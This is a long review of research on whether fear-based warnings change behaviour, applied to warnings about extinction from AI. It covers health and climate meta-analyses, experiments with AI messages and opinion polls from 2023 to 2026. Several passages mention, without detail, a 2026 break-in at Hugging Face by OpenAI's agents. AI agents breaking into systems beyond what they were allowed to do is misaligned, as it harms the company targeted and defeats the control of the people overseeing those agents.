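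The two averages also differ less than the papers' conclusions do. Peters, Ruiter and Kok's average of 0.11 had a *p*-value of 0.22, which implies a plausible range from about −0.07 to 0.29. The top of that range is the average that Tannenbaum and colleagues found. Eight experiments are too few to show whether fear changes behaviour a little or not at all.

Kok, Peters, Ruiter and two colleagues objected in 2018 that people who don't feel able to cope with a threat react defensively, and that many health campaigns use fear only because it seems obvious that scaring people will make them change. According to Malouff's *What constitutes evidence that fear appeals have positive effects on health behaviour?* (2018), their main argument is that no convincing experiment shows that fear appeals change health behaviour in people who lack high self-efficacy. They think showing this would require an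 experiment that randomly assigns people to a frightening or a less frightening message, at both high and low efficacy, and then records what they do.

White and Albarracín (2018) replied by defending the claim in their title, *Investigating Belief Falsehood. Fear Appeals Do Change Behavior in Experimental Laboratory Studies*. In another reply, *Pictorial cigarette pack warnings increase quitting*, Brewer, Hall and Noar (2018) pointed to recent evidence that pictures on cigarette packs reduce smoking. The smoking evidence is a good answer to anyone who thinks that frightening people never works, but a weaker one to Kok and his colleagues' point about efficacy, because smokers know the remedy and many think they could manage it.

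Newer research still rarely tests whether fear appeals change behaviour as well as intentions. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviews 54 articles, 42 of them published from 2020 onwards. Fear appeals generally led people to look for more information, talk about the subject more, view vaccination more favourably and intend to get vaccinated. Only one article, by Sato and Takasaki, measured whether people got vaccinated. In that study, uptake was the same whether or not a flipchart about tetanus included a fear appeal.

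Both camps found that frightening messages have more effect when people believe in a remedy. On warnings without a remedy, they disagree about whether fear achieves anything when people lack that belief, and the experiments that could settle this are the scarcest.

### Dangers that one person cannot avert

About 80% of the messages in Bigsby and Albarracín's collection were about health, and nearly half the samples included people aged 18 to 22. A young woman who reads about HIV can greatly reduce her own risk by using a condom, whether or not anyone else does. She can reduce her risk from superintelligence only by helping to reduce everyone's.

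Ignoring a warning does a person less harm when she could have done little to avert the danger herself. A smoker who decides that the warnings are exaggerated may die as a result. Someone who decides that AI warnings are exaggerated worries less and faces practically the same danger as before, since her own letter or vote would almost certainly not have changed the outcome. Researchers call denial and avoidance "maladaptive", which makes sense when a person could have protected herself. When only governments can avert the danger, avoidance may be sensible for each individual but disastrous if everyone does it.

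The closest match to AI in the meta-analysis is a group of 11 comparisons about environmental and social problems, with 2,228 participants. The average effect was only 0.06, compared with 0.55 for cancer and 0.52 for messages about vaccines, other diseases and weight. This low figure is a reason to be cautious about applying the health results to AI, but it is only weak evidence that fear does little when no individual can avert the danger. Messages about dental hygiene had an effect of just 0.10, even though people can brush their own teeth, and Tannenbaum and colleagues found no reliable differences between topics.

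When a danger requires many people to act together, Witte's two beliefs are not enough to make a person act. A citizen may think that a treaty would stop superintelligence and know that she can write to her senator, and still do nothing because she expects hardly anyone else to write. She lacks collective efficacy. Yudkowsky and Soares's conditional pledge to march in Washington would assure her that she won't be marching alone, but not that the march would persuade the government.

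An AI warning can fail for a reason that more facts about AI will not fix. A listener may accept everything the warner says about the danger and a proposed treaty, but still need to hear how many other citizens share her worry and whether groups like theirs have won before.

### Doom and gloom about the climate

Climate change is a better comparison for AI risk than smoking is, because no individual can stop it alone. Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, tested 11 kinds of climate message on 59,440 people in 63 countries between July 2022 and July 2023. They randomly assigned each person to one of the messages or to a control group, which read a passage from *Great Expectations*.

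One of the 11 used what the researchers call "doom and gloom". Participants first rated how anxious, helpless or hopeful they felt about the climate. They then read, in a text with pictures, that the crisis was moving faster than scientists had thought, and that people who worried about melting glaciers and rising seas were "barely scratching the surface" of the terrors possible within a young adult's lifetime. Afterwards, participants rated their emotions again.

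Everyone then completed the same four measures. They rated their belief in climate change and their support for nine climate policies, both from 0 to 100, and said whether they would share a post on social media. Finally, they could do a tedious task to have real trees planted. They searched pages of 60 numbers for those with an even first digit and an odd second digit, and the researchers paid for one tree per completed page, up to eight.

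The results for the gloomy message point in different directions:

- *Belief* hardly moved. None of the 11 messages raised it by more than 2.3 points, and that result came from a different one, which made climate change feel close to home.
- *Policy support* did not fall on average, but it appeared to fall among people who had doubted climate change or been unsure about it.
- *Willingness to share* rose by 12.1%, the largest increase for any of the messages, and it rose even among people who mostly did not believe in climate change.
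- *Tree planting* fell.

People on both sides of the argument about AI warnings could quote this study selectively. Defenders could cite its finding that gloom was the most effective way to get people to spread the message, and critics could cite its finding that gloom made people less willing to do any work.

The post that people agreed to share told readers that cutting meat and dairy from two of their three daily meals could reduce their food-related carbon emissions by 60%, and called this an easy way to fight climate change. So people who had just read a warning without a remedy were more willing to pass on a remedy when given one. This gives some support to the idea that fear creates a demand for solutions. It does not show that they would have passed on the warning itself, and agreeing to share a post when a researcher asks takes very little effort.

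The fall in tree planting is hard to interpret because the messages took different amounts of time. The four that appeared to reduce planting took the longest, and people who had set aside a quarter of an hour for a survey may have had less time left to search through numbers. One of these four invited people to work together, and another asked them to write to a child who would read the letter in 2055 about what they had done to protect the planet. Neither sounds likely to cause despair, which suggests that time was at least part of the explanation. But some of the reductions remained when the researchers adjusted for time. They also mention that people who have just read about a vast catastrophe may see planting a few trees as pointless. Witte would call this low response efficacy, and the participants' judgment may have been correct.

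The loss of policy support among doubters is the most worrying result for people who warn about AI. It affected people whose initial belief in climate change was below about 65 on the 100-point scale. They were a minority, because average belief across the 63 countries was almost 86. People probably doubt that superintelligence will kill everyone far more than they doubt climate change, so doubters could be a much larger part of the audience for gloomy messages about AI. This is a guess, since people may doubt the two dangers for different reasons.

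### Showing people that collective action has worked

Another of the 11 messages addressed collective efficacy directly. It said that people still had time to make a difference if they came together to demand change. Its examples of past success included the effort to restore the ozone layer and a campaign in the American Midwest, after which five governors agreed to build a charging network for electric vehicles. Vlasceanu and colleagues found that this message raised belief in climate change among people who were unsure about it, and raised support for climate policy among people who already believed in climate change at least moderately. None of the 11 messages led people to plant more trees than the comparison group.

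The invitation to work together did worse. It said that others were already reducing their carbon footprints and asked people to join in, but gave no examples of success. Among people with very low belief in climate change, it reduced willingness to share the post by up to 12%. The comparison is loose because the two messages differed in several ways, but it fits the view that people need evidence that a group can succeed, and that hearing the group exists does little to motivate them. People who warn about AI would have to take such evidence from other campaigns, because efforts to stop a superintelligence have no successes to cite yet.

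Telling individuals about their own small part in a collective problem seems to be a poor way to get them to act. *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change* (2025) reports a comparison of climate messages in which showing people their personal carbon footprints failed to change their behaviour, although large environmental organisations promote the method. Someone who sees her footprint learns how much she contributes to the problem, and she may reasonably conclude that removing her share would make no visible difference.

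Experts had trouble foreseeing results like these. In a forecasting study linked to the 63-country experiment, academics and members of the public predicted how the messages would affect the American participants. The academics' predictions were more accurate than the public's on belief and policy support. On tree planting, neither group predicted better than simple rules such as assuming that the messages would have no effect. MIRI and its more moderate allies make a similar prediction when they say which AI warnings will move people to act, and neither has much reason to trust its instincts.

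## Experiments with warnings about AI

Experiments on smoking and climate change give only indirect evidence of how people respond to warnings about superintelligence. A few researchers have tested AI warnings directly on Americans and Britons, mostly by asking them afterwards what they thought.

### Fear, hope and support for a remedy

In one of the first of these experiments, before 2025, Johanna Roniger, then a master's student at the University of Oxford, randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to read one of three articles about AI or to join a control group. All three articles explained that AI was advancing rapidly and that future systems could cause a catastrophe, either through misuse or by getting out of control. The fear article dealt only with these risks, the hope article described promising efforts to reduce them, and the mixed article began with fear and moved on to hope.

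Participants rated the risk from AI on a scale from 1 (extremely low) to 7 (extremely high). The fear article raised their ratings most, followed by the mixed article and then the hope article. Among people who read the fear article, 9% gave the top rating, compared with 2% of the control group. They were a third as likely as the control group to give the lowest rating.

Roniger then asked about two remedies. All three articles raised support for the first, a federal agency that would regulate AI much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. Support was highest among people who had read the hope article, but the differences between the articles were small enough to be due to chance. The fear article had the strongest effect on support for the second remedy, a six-month pause in some AI development.

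She also tried to explain why the articles had these effects. People who felt more afraid were more likely to support the agency, which should have favoured the fear article. The hope article seems to have made up for this because its readers were more confident that regulation would work (response efficacy) and found it more credible. Support for the pause was higher among people who felt more afraid and lower among those who felt more hopeful. These explanations are less certain than the comparison between articles, because Roniger could randomly assign the articles but not readers' feelings. People who already worried about AI may have been both easier to frighten and more likely to support an agency.

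The fear article offered no remedy, yet its readers were more willing to support one when Roniger suggested it. This gives some support to the claim that warnings create the will to find a remedy, although ticking a box in favour of a pause takes much less will than campaigning for one. Comparing the fear article with the mixed one comes closest to testing whether a warning should include a remedy. Including hope reduced the perceived risk and did not significantly increase support for regulation. But the mixed article was a blend of the other two, so it differed from the fear article in more than one way. Its good news was also about what other people were doing, so a reader could reasonably conclude that those people had the problem under control.

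A reader from the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns on the subject, pointed out that Roniger had used only one article for each emotion, so something else about an article, such as a striking example, could have caused the differences. Roniger herself advises caution. It was her first study of this kind, she had one summer to write it, and she says she tested too many things without robust hypotheses, which can produce a few significant results by chance.

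### Getting people to believe the danger

Someone who thinks the idea of extinction by AI is absurd will not wonder what could prevent it. Kestin and Soares (2026) measured how much one evening could change people's minds in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. The event, held at Harvard in March 2026, was about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares made his case in about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned and challenged him for 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13. Of roughly 180 attendees, 89 answered the same anonymous survey before and after.

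The main question was how likely future AI was to cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, if companies carried on largely unimpeded. People chose one of seven ranges, and the median answer rose from 40–60% to 60–80%. This makes the change look larger than it was, because a median can only move from one range to another. If each answer counts as the middle of its range, the average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Fifty-four people did not change their answer, 29 raised it and 6 lowered it.

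People who were new to the subject changed their answers most:

| Knowledge of the subject | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The remaining person had known nothing about it. The last row of the table would count against Soares if it held in a larger group, but its 20% is only two of ten experts. Participants also rated their own knowledge, and they did so after the event, when an hour of discussion may have changed how much they thought they had known.

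The audience was far from typical. People had chosen to spend an evening hearing about a book with that title, and their median estimate was already about 50% when they arrived. AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 gave a median of 5%, though they were not asked to assume that companies would go unimpeded. The study had no comparison group, such as an audience that heard a sceptic. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that people may feel pressure to agree with a speaker they have just heard. The speaker in this study also helped write the paper.

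Given the survey's wording, a higher estimate shows that respondents believed the conditional warning in the book's title, but not that they thought a ban would work or intended to help bring one about. The survey also asked, in the words of the 2023 statement, whether reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority. Agreement had little room to rise and went from 93% to 96%, but strong agreement rose from 73% to 85%.

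Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups, in late July and August, with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In a dial test, participants turn a dial while listening to a script to show which parts persuade them. The July script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei to make catastrophe believable. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

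Between the two rounds, more details emerged about the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Engagious replaced the three executives with an account of the incident. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. Engagious says the change had "a sizable persuasive effect" and that people no longer saw future dangers as implausible fearmongering.

That is plausible, but Engagious gives neither the number of participants nor their dial scores, so nobody can check how large the effect was. It also made other changes to the script that could have helped. The August version included an admission that the danger sounded like science fiction, and it replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber, which had not convinced participants, with a more successful claim that AI is dehumanising.

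Both scripts ended with specific regulations, including compulsory reports of dangerous incidents, government testing and a "kill switch" for use in a crisis. Reactions to these bear more directly on the value of naming a remedy. Conservatives mistrusted bureaucracy, so they were more receptive to specific measures than to "more regulation" in general. Some liberals liked the measures but doubted that companies would obey them or that officials would enforce them competently. One woman who asked, "Who's regulating the regulators?" lacked response efficacy, the belief that a remedy would work, even though the script had named one.

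In July, participants supported the regulations whether or not they worried about future catastrophe. If the wider public is similar, campaigners may not need to frighten people with extinction to win support for moderate rules, though they may need to for stricter ones. In Roniger's study, the fear article did best on the pause, the more drastic of her two remedies. The kind of global ban Yudkowsky and Soares want would be far more drastic than either.

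### Which dangers people find most compelling

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) compared messages about extinction with messages about the everyday harms of AI. Over two days in October 2025, they tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling. A message picked as most and least compelling equally often scored zero.

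Messages about jobs scored highest, those about children also did well, and those about existential risk came last. In their summary, Trippenbach and colleagues call existential risk the weakest theme "across all demographics", but in their detailed results it came last or second to last in most groups, and fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24.

They conclude that jobs and children have "the highest potential to mobilize people". They describe the survey as a way to find out which messages would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. But they report that people chose the message they found most compelling, and someone can find a message about jobs compelling without intending to act on it.

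The method also measures how strongly people prefer some messages to others, but not how much any of them would achieve. Suppose 5% of readers would sign a petition after reading a message about jobs, 4% would sign after reading one about extinction, and every reader finds the jobs message slightly more compelling. The extinction message would lose every comparison between them, although it would bring in four signatures for every five the jobs message brought in. The survey also had no control group, so it can't show that even the winning messages would have any effect.

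Trippenbach and colleagues' focus groups give a reason to doubt that warnings about AI would lead people to put pressure on governments. Participants cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the threat to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. Someone who responds to a warning by taking an accountancy course has acted on it without putting pressure on a government.

Three sentences are also a small sample of the possible messages about extinction. The mental health theme did badly largely because of one message, about a chatbot therapist who made the speaker doubt what was real, and without it the theme's average was zero. One better or worse sentence about extinction might have changed the extinction theme's score as much.

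Trippenbach and colleagues offer three explanations for why extinction fails to engage people. People avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and respond less to dangers unconnected to their own lives. The researchers acknowledge that these ideas come from research on other subjects, and that nobody has directly tested whether they apply to AI warnings. The first explanation fits the results poorly, because weapons of mass destruction also involve death but did better than extinction, and focus groups discussing children repeatedly brought up teenagers who had died after using chatbots. The lack of a personal connection seems a better explanation, since parents can easily imagine their own child talking to a chatbot.

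The authors work for the Seismic Foundation, Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, which campaign on the subject, and the paper argues openly for mobilising the public. Seismic had already surveyed five countries that June to find out which groups would respond to messages about AI and which concerns would interest them, so the authors had some stake in finding that everyday concerns work best. They also take the risk of extinction seriously, so they had no obvious reason to want warnings about it to come last.

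Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements, planned to have different groups read about different harms, then record both their intentions and real actions such as signing a petition. *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, its funding proposal on Manifund, says that polls show widespread concern about AI but that few people act on it. Social Change Lab too had an interest in the results, because it wanted to produce evidence that AI safety campaigners could use.

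In March 2026 Social Change Lab reported a preregistered randomised trial with 3,467 British adults. On its index of willingness to act, environmental harms scored highest, at 100. Job losses scored 58, harm to relationships 38 and human extinction 14, the lowest. The top score of 100 suggests that the index is relative. If so, a score of 14 does not mean that 14% of people were willing to act, or that the environmental message was seven times as effective as the extinction message.

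The two studies found the same result about extinction using different methods in different countries, which makes it more credible than either study alone would. They also suggest that people's concern about a risk is a poor predictor of their willingness to act on it. In Seismic's five-country survey, slightly more people were concerned about AI's effect on relationships (60%) than on jobs (57%), but people in Britain were much less willing to act over relationships than over jobs.

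### Should a warning open with extinction?

Results like these have led some campaigners to argue that people who fear superintelligence should stop opening with extinction. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that politicians respond to salient issues, and that three years of extinction warnings have not made AI one, but worries about jobs and children could. The public would then demand laws such as safety tests before release, independent audits and protection for whistleblowers, which would also cover more dangerous systems. Their model is environmental politics, where separate campaigns on air quality, wildlife and energy grew into a single cause. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* likewise credits climate campaigners with making a global problem tangible by linking it to immediate harms such as traffic pollution.

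The argument is also attractive because a campaign that opens with chatbots can recruit both people who expect the end of the world and people who think superintelligence is a fantasy. The skeptics will not join a movement to stop superintelligence, but they may well support independent testing of chatbots.

The weakest step is the one from everyday harms to protection against extinction, which Trippenbach and colleagues admit may not happen. Anger about a teenager's suicide could lead to an age limit for chatbots, and politicians might then consider the matter closed. Even the stronger laws might do little about superintelligence. If nobody knows how to align a superintelligence, an auditor can report that the developer has no solution but can't provide one. Someone who thinks only a ban on large training runs would be enough has little reason to expect a campaign about jobs to produce that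 ban.

Honesty is a further difficulty. Soares objected to advisers who feared superintelligence but talked to officials only about bioweapons, and he could say the same of a campaigner who expects extinction but talks only about jobs. The objection is much weaker if the campaigner raises both but starts with jobs. The Engagious scripts began with jobs, data centres and children, then said that AI by itself could threaten humanity, so listeners heard the whole case. But Engagious did not test a script that opened with extinction, so its tests don't show whether starting with everyday harms made a difference.

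Some people think campaigners can succeed without a complete remedy. Transformer quotes the computer scientist Erik Hoel, who wrote in 2023 that nobody in 1970 needed a foolproof plan to solve climate change before taking up activism. He advised AI safety advocates to copy what worked for the climate movement, "basically panic, lobbying, and outrage". Climate campaigners could tell people to burn less fuel, which was a useful step even without a full plan. The nearest equivalent for AI would be to train fewer large models, and a warning that included this advice would offer a remedy.

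Protest turnout and petition signatures do not clearly show whether opening with everyday harms draws more support than warning of extinction. About 300 people marched in London in February 2026, in what PauseAI UK, one of the organisers, calls the largest protest ever to focus exclusively on the risks of AI. Around the same time, a petition against one proposed data centre in Pennsylvania collected more than 1,800 signatures, and the project did not go ahead. The difference in numbers seems to favour everyday harms, but the march did not test the extinction message alone. PauseAI UK organised it with Pull the Plug, a group concerned with AI's existing harms, and the two groups were present in equal numbers. Marching through London also takes much more effort than signing a petition.

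The two campaigns also differed in their remedies. Residents who oppose a data centre know what would stop it, and the people who can refuse permission often live nearby. A marcher who fears extinction needs the governments of the United States and China to act. The comparisons between messages have the same problem. People can easily imagine a law that keeps children away from certain chatbots, but few can imagine one that would stop a superintelligence. Warnings about extinction may do badly because extinction is remote and abstract, because people don't believe the warnings, or because they can't see what anyone would do about it. Comparing themes can't show which explanation is right. If the last one is, campaigners should attach a believable remedy to the warning before they give up on warning about extinction.

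### What people said and what they did

None of these studies compared two warnings that differed only in whether they named a remedy. They also contain very little evidence about behaviour, as the table shows.

| What researchers measured | Study | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in the danger | Roniger | Ratings of risk and likelihood |
| | Kestin and Soares | Probability of extinction or severe disempowerment |
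| | Engagious | Reactions to a script |
| Support for policies | Roniger | Support for a regulator and a pause |
| | Engagious | Reactions to proposed regulations |
| Intention to act | Roniger | Plans to read or talk about the risks |
| | Social Change Lab | Index of willingness to act |
| How compelling a message is | Trippenbach and colleagues | Choice of best and worst messages |
| Behaviour | Social Change Lab | Signing a real petition |

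To measure intention, Roniger asked only whether people expected to look for more information or start a conversation about AI's risks in the next six months. Both the fear article and the hope article raised these intentions slightly above the control group's, and people who felt more fear or hope tended to have stronger intentions. She did not check six months later whether anyone had done either.

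The petition is the only entry in the last category. More than a quarter of the people in Social Change Lab's trial signed it, but that figure combines people who read about different harms, so it does not show that any particular message caused people to sign. The petition also called for AI regulation, so people who had read about extinction were given a remedy, and a way to support it, before the researchers recorded whether they signed.

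Research on other subjects shows the risk of assuming that feelings or intentions will lead to action. *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026) reports a randomised test of climate messages with about 1,650 people. Compared with the control group, readers of the messages felt worse about a future in which society failed to act and better about one in which it succeeded. The researchers detected no effect on the measures of behaviour they had chosen in advance, so asking only about feelings would have made the messages look successful.

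Anger was the only emotion that predicted action in Social Change Lab's trial, but *Moral outrage predicts the virality of petitions for change on social media* gives campaigners a reason to be cautious about provoking it. The researchers analysed nearly 1.3 million posts on X that linked to 24,785 petitions on Change.org. Posts that expressed outrage got more likes and reposts. Outrage was associated with more signatures through this wider circulation, but with fewer once the researchers controlled for how widely the posts had spread. These are correlations, and petitions that provoke outrage may differ from others in many ways. Still, judging those posts by likes and reposts would have overestimated how well outrage persuades people to sign.

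If researchers give people a warning without a remedy and then hand them a petition, they have supplied a remedy themselves. A better test of remedies would give one group the bare warning and another group the same warning with a sentence that names a law and explains how to support it. A month later, researchers would ask both groups whether they had contacted a politician or joined a campaign. Few people would have done either, so the groups would need to be large. If the true rates were 1% and 2%, researchers would need about 2,300 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Roughly 4,600 people would have to answer the follow-up survey, about a third more than took part in Social Change Lab's trial.

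## Attention, worry and credibility when warnings are repeated

Volunteers in an experiment read one warning and answer questions a few minutes later. But the public has been hearing since 2023 that AI might kill them, from executives, professors, authors and recently resigned researchers. Years of warnings could have effects that a single one doesn't. They might draw attention away from harm that AI is already doing, or people might get used to them. If the predicted dates pass without a catastrophe, people might also stop believing whoever gives the next warning.

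### Do extinction warnings distract from present harms?

In June 2023, a few weeks after the 22-word statement, *Nature* ran an editorial headed "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), an essay on how societies assess risk, responds by asking why people shouldn't care about both kinds of danger. That is a fair reply to anyone who thinks extinction isn't worth discussing, but it doesn't address the claim that hearing more about extinction makes people care less about harms such as biased hiring software, even if they should care about both.

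Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran the best test so far in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They conducted three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, and recorded their hypotheses and planned analyses before collecting data. Some participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk. Others saw headlines about its immediate effects on society, or about its benefits. The researchers then asked participants how much different risks concerned them.

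The catastrophic headlines raised concern about catastrophe without lowering concern about immediate harms, which worried participants much more than existential risk did. The University of Zurich's announcement of the study quotes Hoes as saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. She called the subject of extinction warnings "sci-fi doom" in a post quoted in *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, so she had no obvious wish to defend the people who give them.

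This is good evidence against the simplest form of the claim, that reading about one danger makes a person care less about another. It is weaker evidence about the effect of years of warnings, because a few headlines add little to what participants had already heard. The questions also let participants say they were very worried about both extinction and biased software, whereas newspapers have limited front-page space and regulators have limited staff, so they have to prioritize.

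*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction between individuals and institutions. It treats the experiments as evidence that individuals are not distracted, but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential agendas for governing AI can make documented social and environmental harms less visible.

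Suppose a parliamentary committee holds ten hearings a year on AI, all about present harms. If extinction warnings lead it to give four of the ten to superintelligence, present harms lose four hearings, even if every member cares about them as much as before. If the warnings lead it to hold twenty hearings and give eight to superintelligence, present harms gain two. To settle the dispute, we would need to know whether the warnings increase the total attention that institutions give to AI, and headline experiments can't show that.

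### Worry and attention behave differently

Pinker wrote that people can only pay attention to and worry about so much. This is close to a hypothesis that psychologists call the finite pool of worry, which holds that people have a limited capacity for worry, so when they worry more about one danger they worry less about others. Elke Weber, who studies how people judge risks, applied the hypothesis to climate change in 2006.

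Scruggs and Benegal (2012), in *Declining Public Concern about Climate Change*, linked a fall in climate concern in the United States and Europe to the recession that followed the financial crisis. This fits the idea that people have a limited capacity for worry. But people who lost their jobs may have become less patient with expensive climate policies without becoming less worried about the climate.

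The COVID-19 pandemic was a harder test, because a frightening new danger arrived everywhere within weeks. Evensen and colleagues (2021) questioned the same 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and June 2020, and found little sign that they had become less concerned about climate change. Sisco and colleagues (2023), in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry and Finite Pool of Attention hypotheses*, measured worry and attention separately. They found that attention to climate change fell as attention to the virus rose, but worry about climate change did not fall as worry about the virus grew.

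If AI is similar, Hoes and Gilardi looked for competition between dangers in people's worry, where it was least likely to appear. Extinction warnings probably don't make people worry less about other things, but they could still draw attention away from them.

*US public attitudes towards artificial intelligence wave 2*, a survey report by the research group Rethink Priorities, also suggests that Americans worry about catastrophic and practical problems together. This is weaker evidence than an experiment, because some people worry about most things and would report both worries even if a warning about one reduced the other.

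### How long attention lasts

Public curiosity about extinction by AI has come in short bursts. Trippenbach and colleagues looked at worldwide Google searches from August 2021 to September 2025. Searches for "AI extinction" peaked in late May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety published its statement. The British government's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park that November had little effect on searches. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero during both events.

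Searches for "AI extinction" rose again in August 2025, when the press was reporting the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had confided in a chatbot. Searches for "AI suicide" jumped, and interest in regulation rose too. This is evidence that public attention to present harms doesn't always reduce attention to extinction. It is only one episode, but it suggests that a news story about one danger from AI can remind people of another.

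Search figures are a rough guide because they rise and fall closely with the news, and Google reports them relative to one another instead of as numbers of people. Someone who fears AI will kill her children may never search for "AI extinction". Trippenbach and colleagues accept that surveys repeated over several years, or the membership figures of campaign groups, would measure lasting interest better. Their data also end a year before Coxon's post.

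Public worry about AI has lasted better than curiosity about it. The Pew Research Center found in 2025 that 50% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021. Rethink Priorities also found more worry in 2024 and 2025 than in 2023. Extinction warnings may have contributed to the increase, but they were probably not the main cause. When Pew asked people who rated AI's risks to society as high why they did so, the most common reason they gave was that AI would weaken human skills and connections. *What's scaring people about AI?* (Travis M.) studied 16 worries about AI and found that misinformation, scams and authoritarian control ranked highest.

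AI seems to have become a more prominent concern more recently. In the Seismic Foundation's survey of five countries in June 2025, unprompted respondents ranked the use of AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. A year later, in a Public First poll of at least 15 countries, AI came ahead of immigration, energy security and geopolitical rivalry (GZERO Media, 2026). The surveys covered different countries and compared AI with different issues, so they can't show how much its rank rose. But the later poll makes it hard to argue that people still worry about AI only when a pollster mentions it. It came out in June 2026, before the break-in at Hugging Face and Coxon's resignation, so neither can explain the result.

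### What 63% of Americans said

Public First polled 2,064 American adults for *Politico* between 13 and 15 September 2026, within a week of Coxon's post. News reports focused on one figure, as in Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026). In the breakdown given in The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. More than a third of the 63% therefore saw only a moderate risk.

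The 2026 *Politico* poll and Ipsos' *Public attitudes to AI* (2023) are too different to show either a large rise in fear or no change. In the Ipsos poll, only 19% of people thought AI was likely to lead to human extinction and 54% thought it unlikely. A direct comparison would suggest that fear more than tripled in under three years, but someone who puts the chance of extinction at 20% could truthfully tell Ipsos that it is unlikely and tell *Politico* that the risk is significant. The closest match to "likely" in the 2026 poll is probably "almost certainly", which 17% chose.

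Different questions can produce very different figures even when the same people answer them. In the summer of 2025 the polling company Verasight asked 1,509 American adults how concerned they were about several issues. Verasight's *People worry about losing human oversight of AI* reports that 85% were at least somewhat concerned about losing oversight. *People worry AI could dominate humans* reports a figure of 69% for the more frightening possibility that AI could dominate humans. In Britain two years earlier, CDEI's *Public Attitudes to Data and AI*, a government survey, reported which risks people considered the greatest. Humans losing control of AI was named by 34%, and the loss of jobs by 45%.

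The newest figure comes from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (30 September 2026), in which 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

| Poll | Date | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ipsos | November 2023 | Likelihood that AI will lead to human extinction | 19% likely |
| CDEI | 2023 | The greatest risks AI poses to society | 34% named loss of control |
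| Verasight | July–August 2025 | Concern about loss of human oversight | 85% at least somewhat |
| Verasight | July–August 2025 | Concern about AI dominating humans | 69% at least somewhat |
| Public First for *Politico* | September 2026 | Risk that AI will destroy humanity | 63% at least moderate |
| Quinnipiac | September 2026 | Concern that AI could threaten human survival | 73% at least somewhat |

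None of the questions in the table repeats an earlier one, so the table can't show a trend. In the same poll, though, Quinnipiac did repeat a question from March 2026, on whether AI would do more harm than good in people's daily lives. In September 2026, 53% expected more harm, little changed from March, although the Hugging Face break-in and a wave of extinction warnings had come in between. This doesn't prove that the warnings had no effect, because people could have become more afraid of extinction without changing their minds about daily life.

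Answers to questions about remedies depend just as much on wording. In the *Politico* poll, 48% supported pausing AI development. When Quinnipiac offered four options, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), based on interviews from the same month, found that most Americans worried about AI acting on its own to harm people, but very few wanted to stop AI completely. A campaigner could cite these results to claim that half the country wants a pause or that almost nobody wants a ban.

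### Did fear of losing control halve?

Some campaigners have repeated a claim that appears to contradict these polls. They say the Seismic Foundation found that public concern about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36% in two years, while warnings of extinction multiplied. If that were true, it would be the best evidence that repeated warnings make people stop listening.

Seismic's own staff describe the trend differently. Trippenbach and colleagues write that concern about loss of control is "holding steady" at around 60% in various polls. They had no reason to hide a fall, because a fall would have supported their argument that extinction warnings don't work.

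Their paper describes only the June 2025 survey, which cannot by itself show a fall over two years, so the 67% would have to come from another survey. For 2023 the paper cites the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation's *International survey of public opinion on AI safety*, which covered nine countries, including Japan and Canada, which Seismic did not survey. If the 67% comes from that survey, part of the difference could be due to the different countries covered.

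Counting the answers differently could account for the rest. If Verasight had counted only people who were "very" or "extremely" concerned about AI dominating humans, its 69% would have been 41%. It is only a guess that something like this produced the 36%. But the claim of a collapse has no visible support, so it isn't good evidence that the public has stopped listening. The description "steady" is somewhat uncertain too, because it also relies on comparing different surveys. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI*, a review of this research, adds that AI is a "varied and shifting concept". People who answered in 2023 may have been thinking of a chatbot, while people who answered in late 2026 may have been thinking of agents that broke into a company.

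### What false alarms do to belief

In experiments described in *Cry Wolf* (1984), the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz told volunteers to expect a painful electric shock, called it off, and later announced another. They reacted with less fear the second time. He called this loss of credibility in warnings after a cancelled threat the false-alarm effect.

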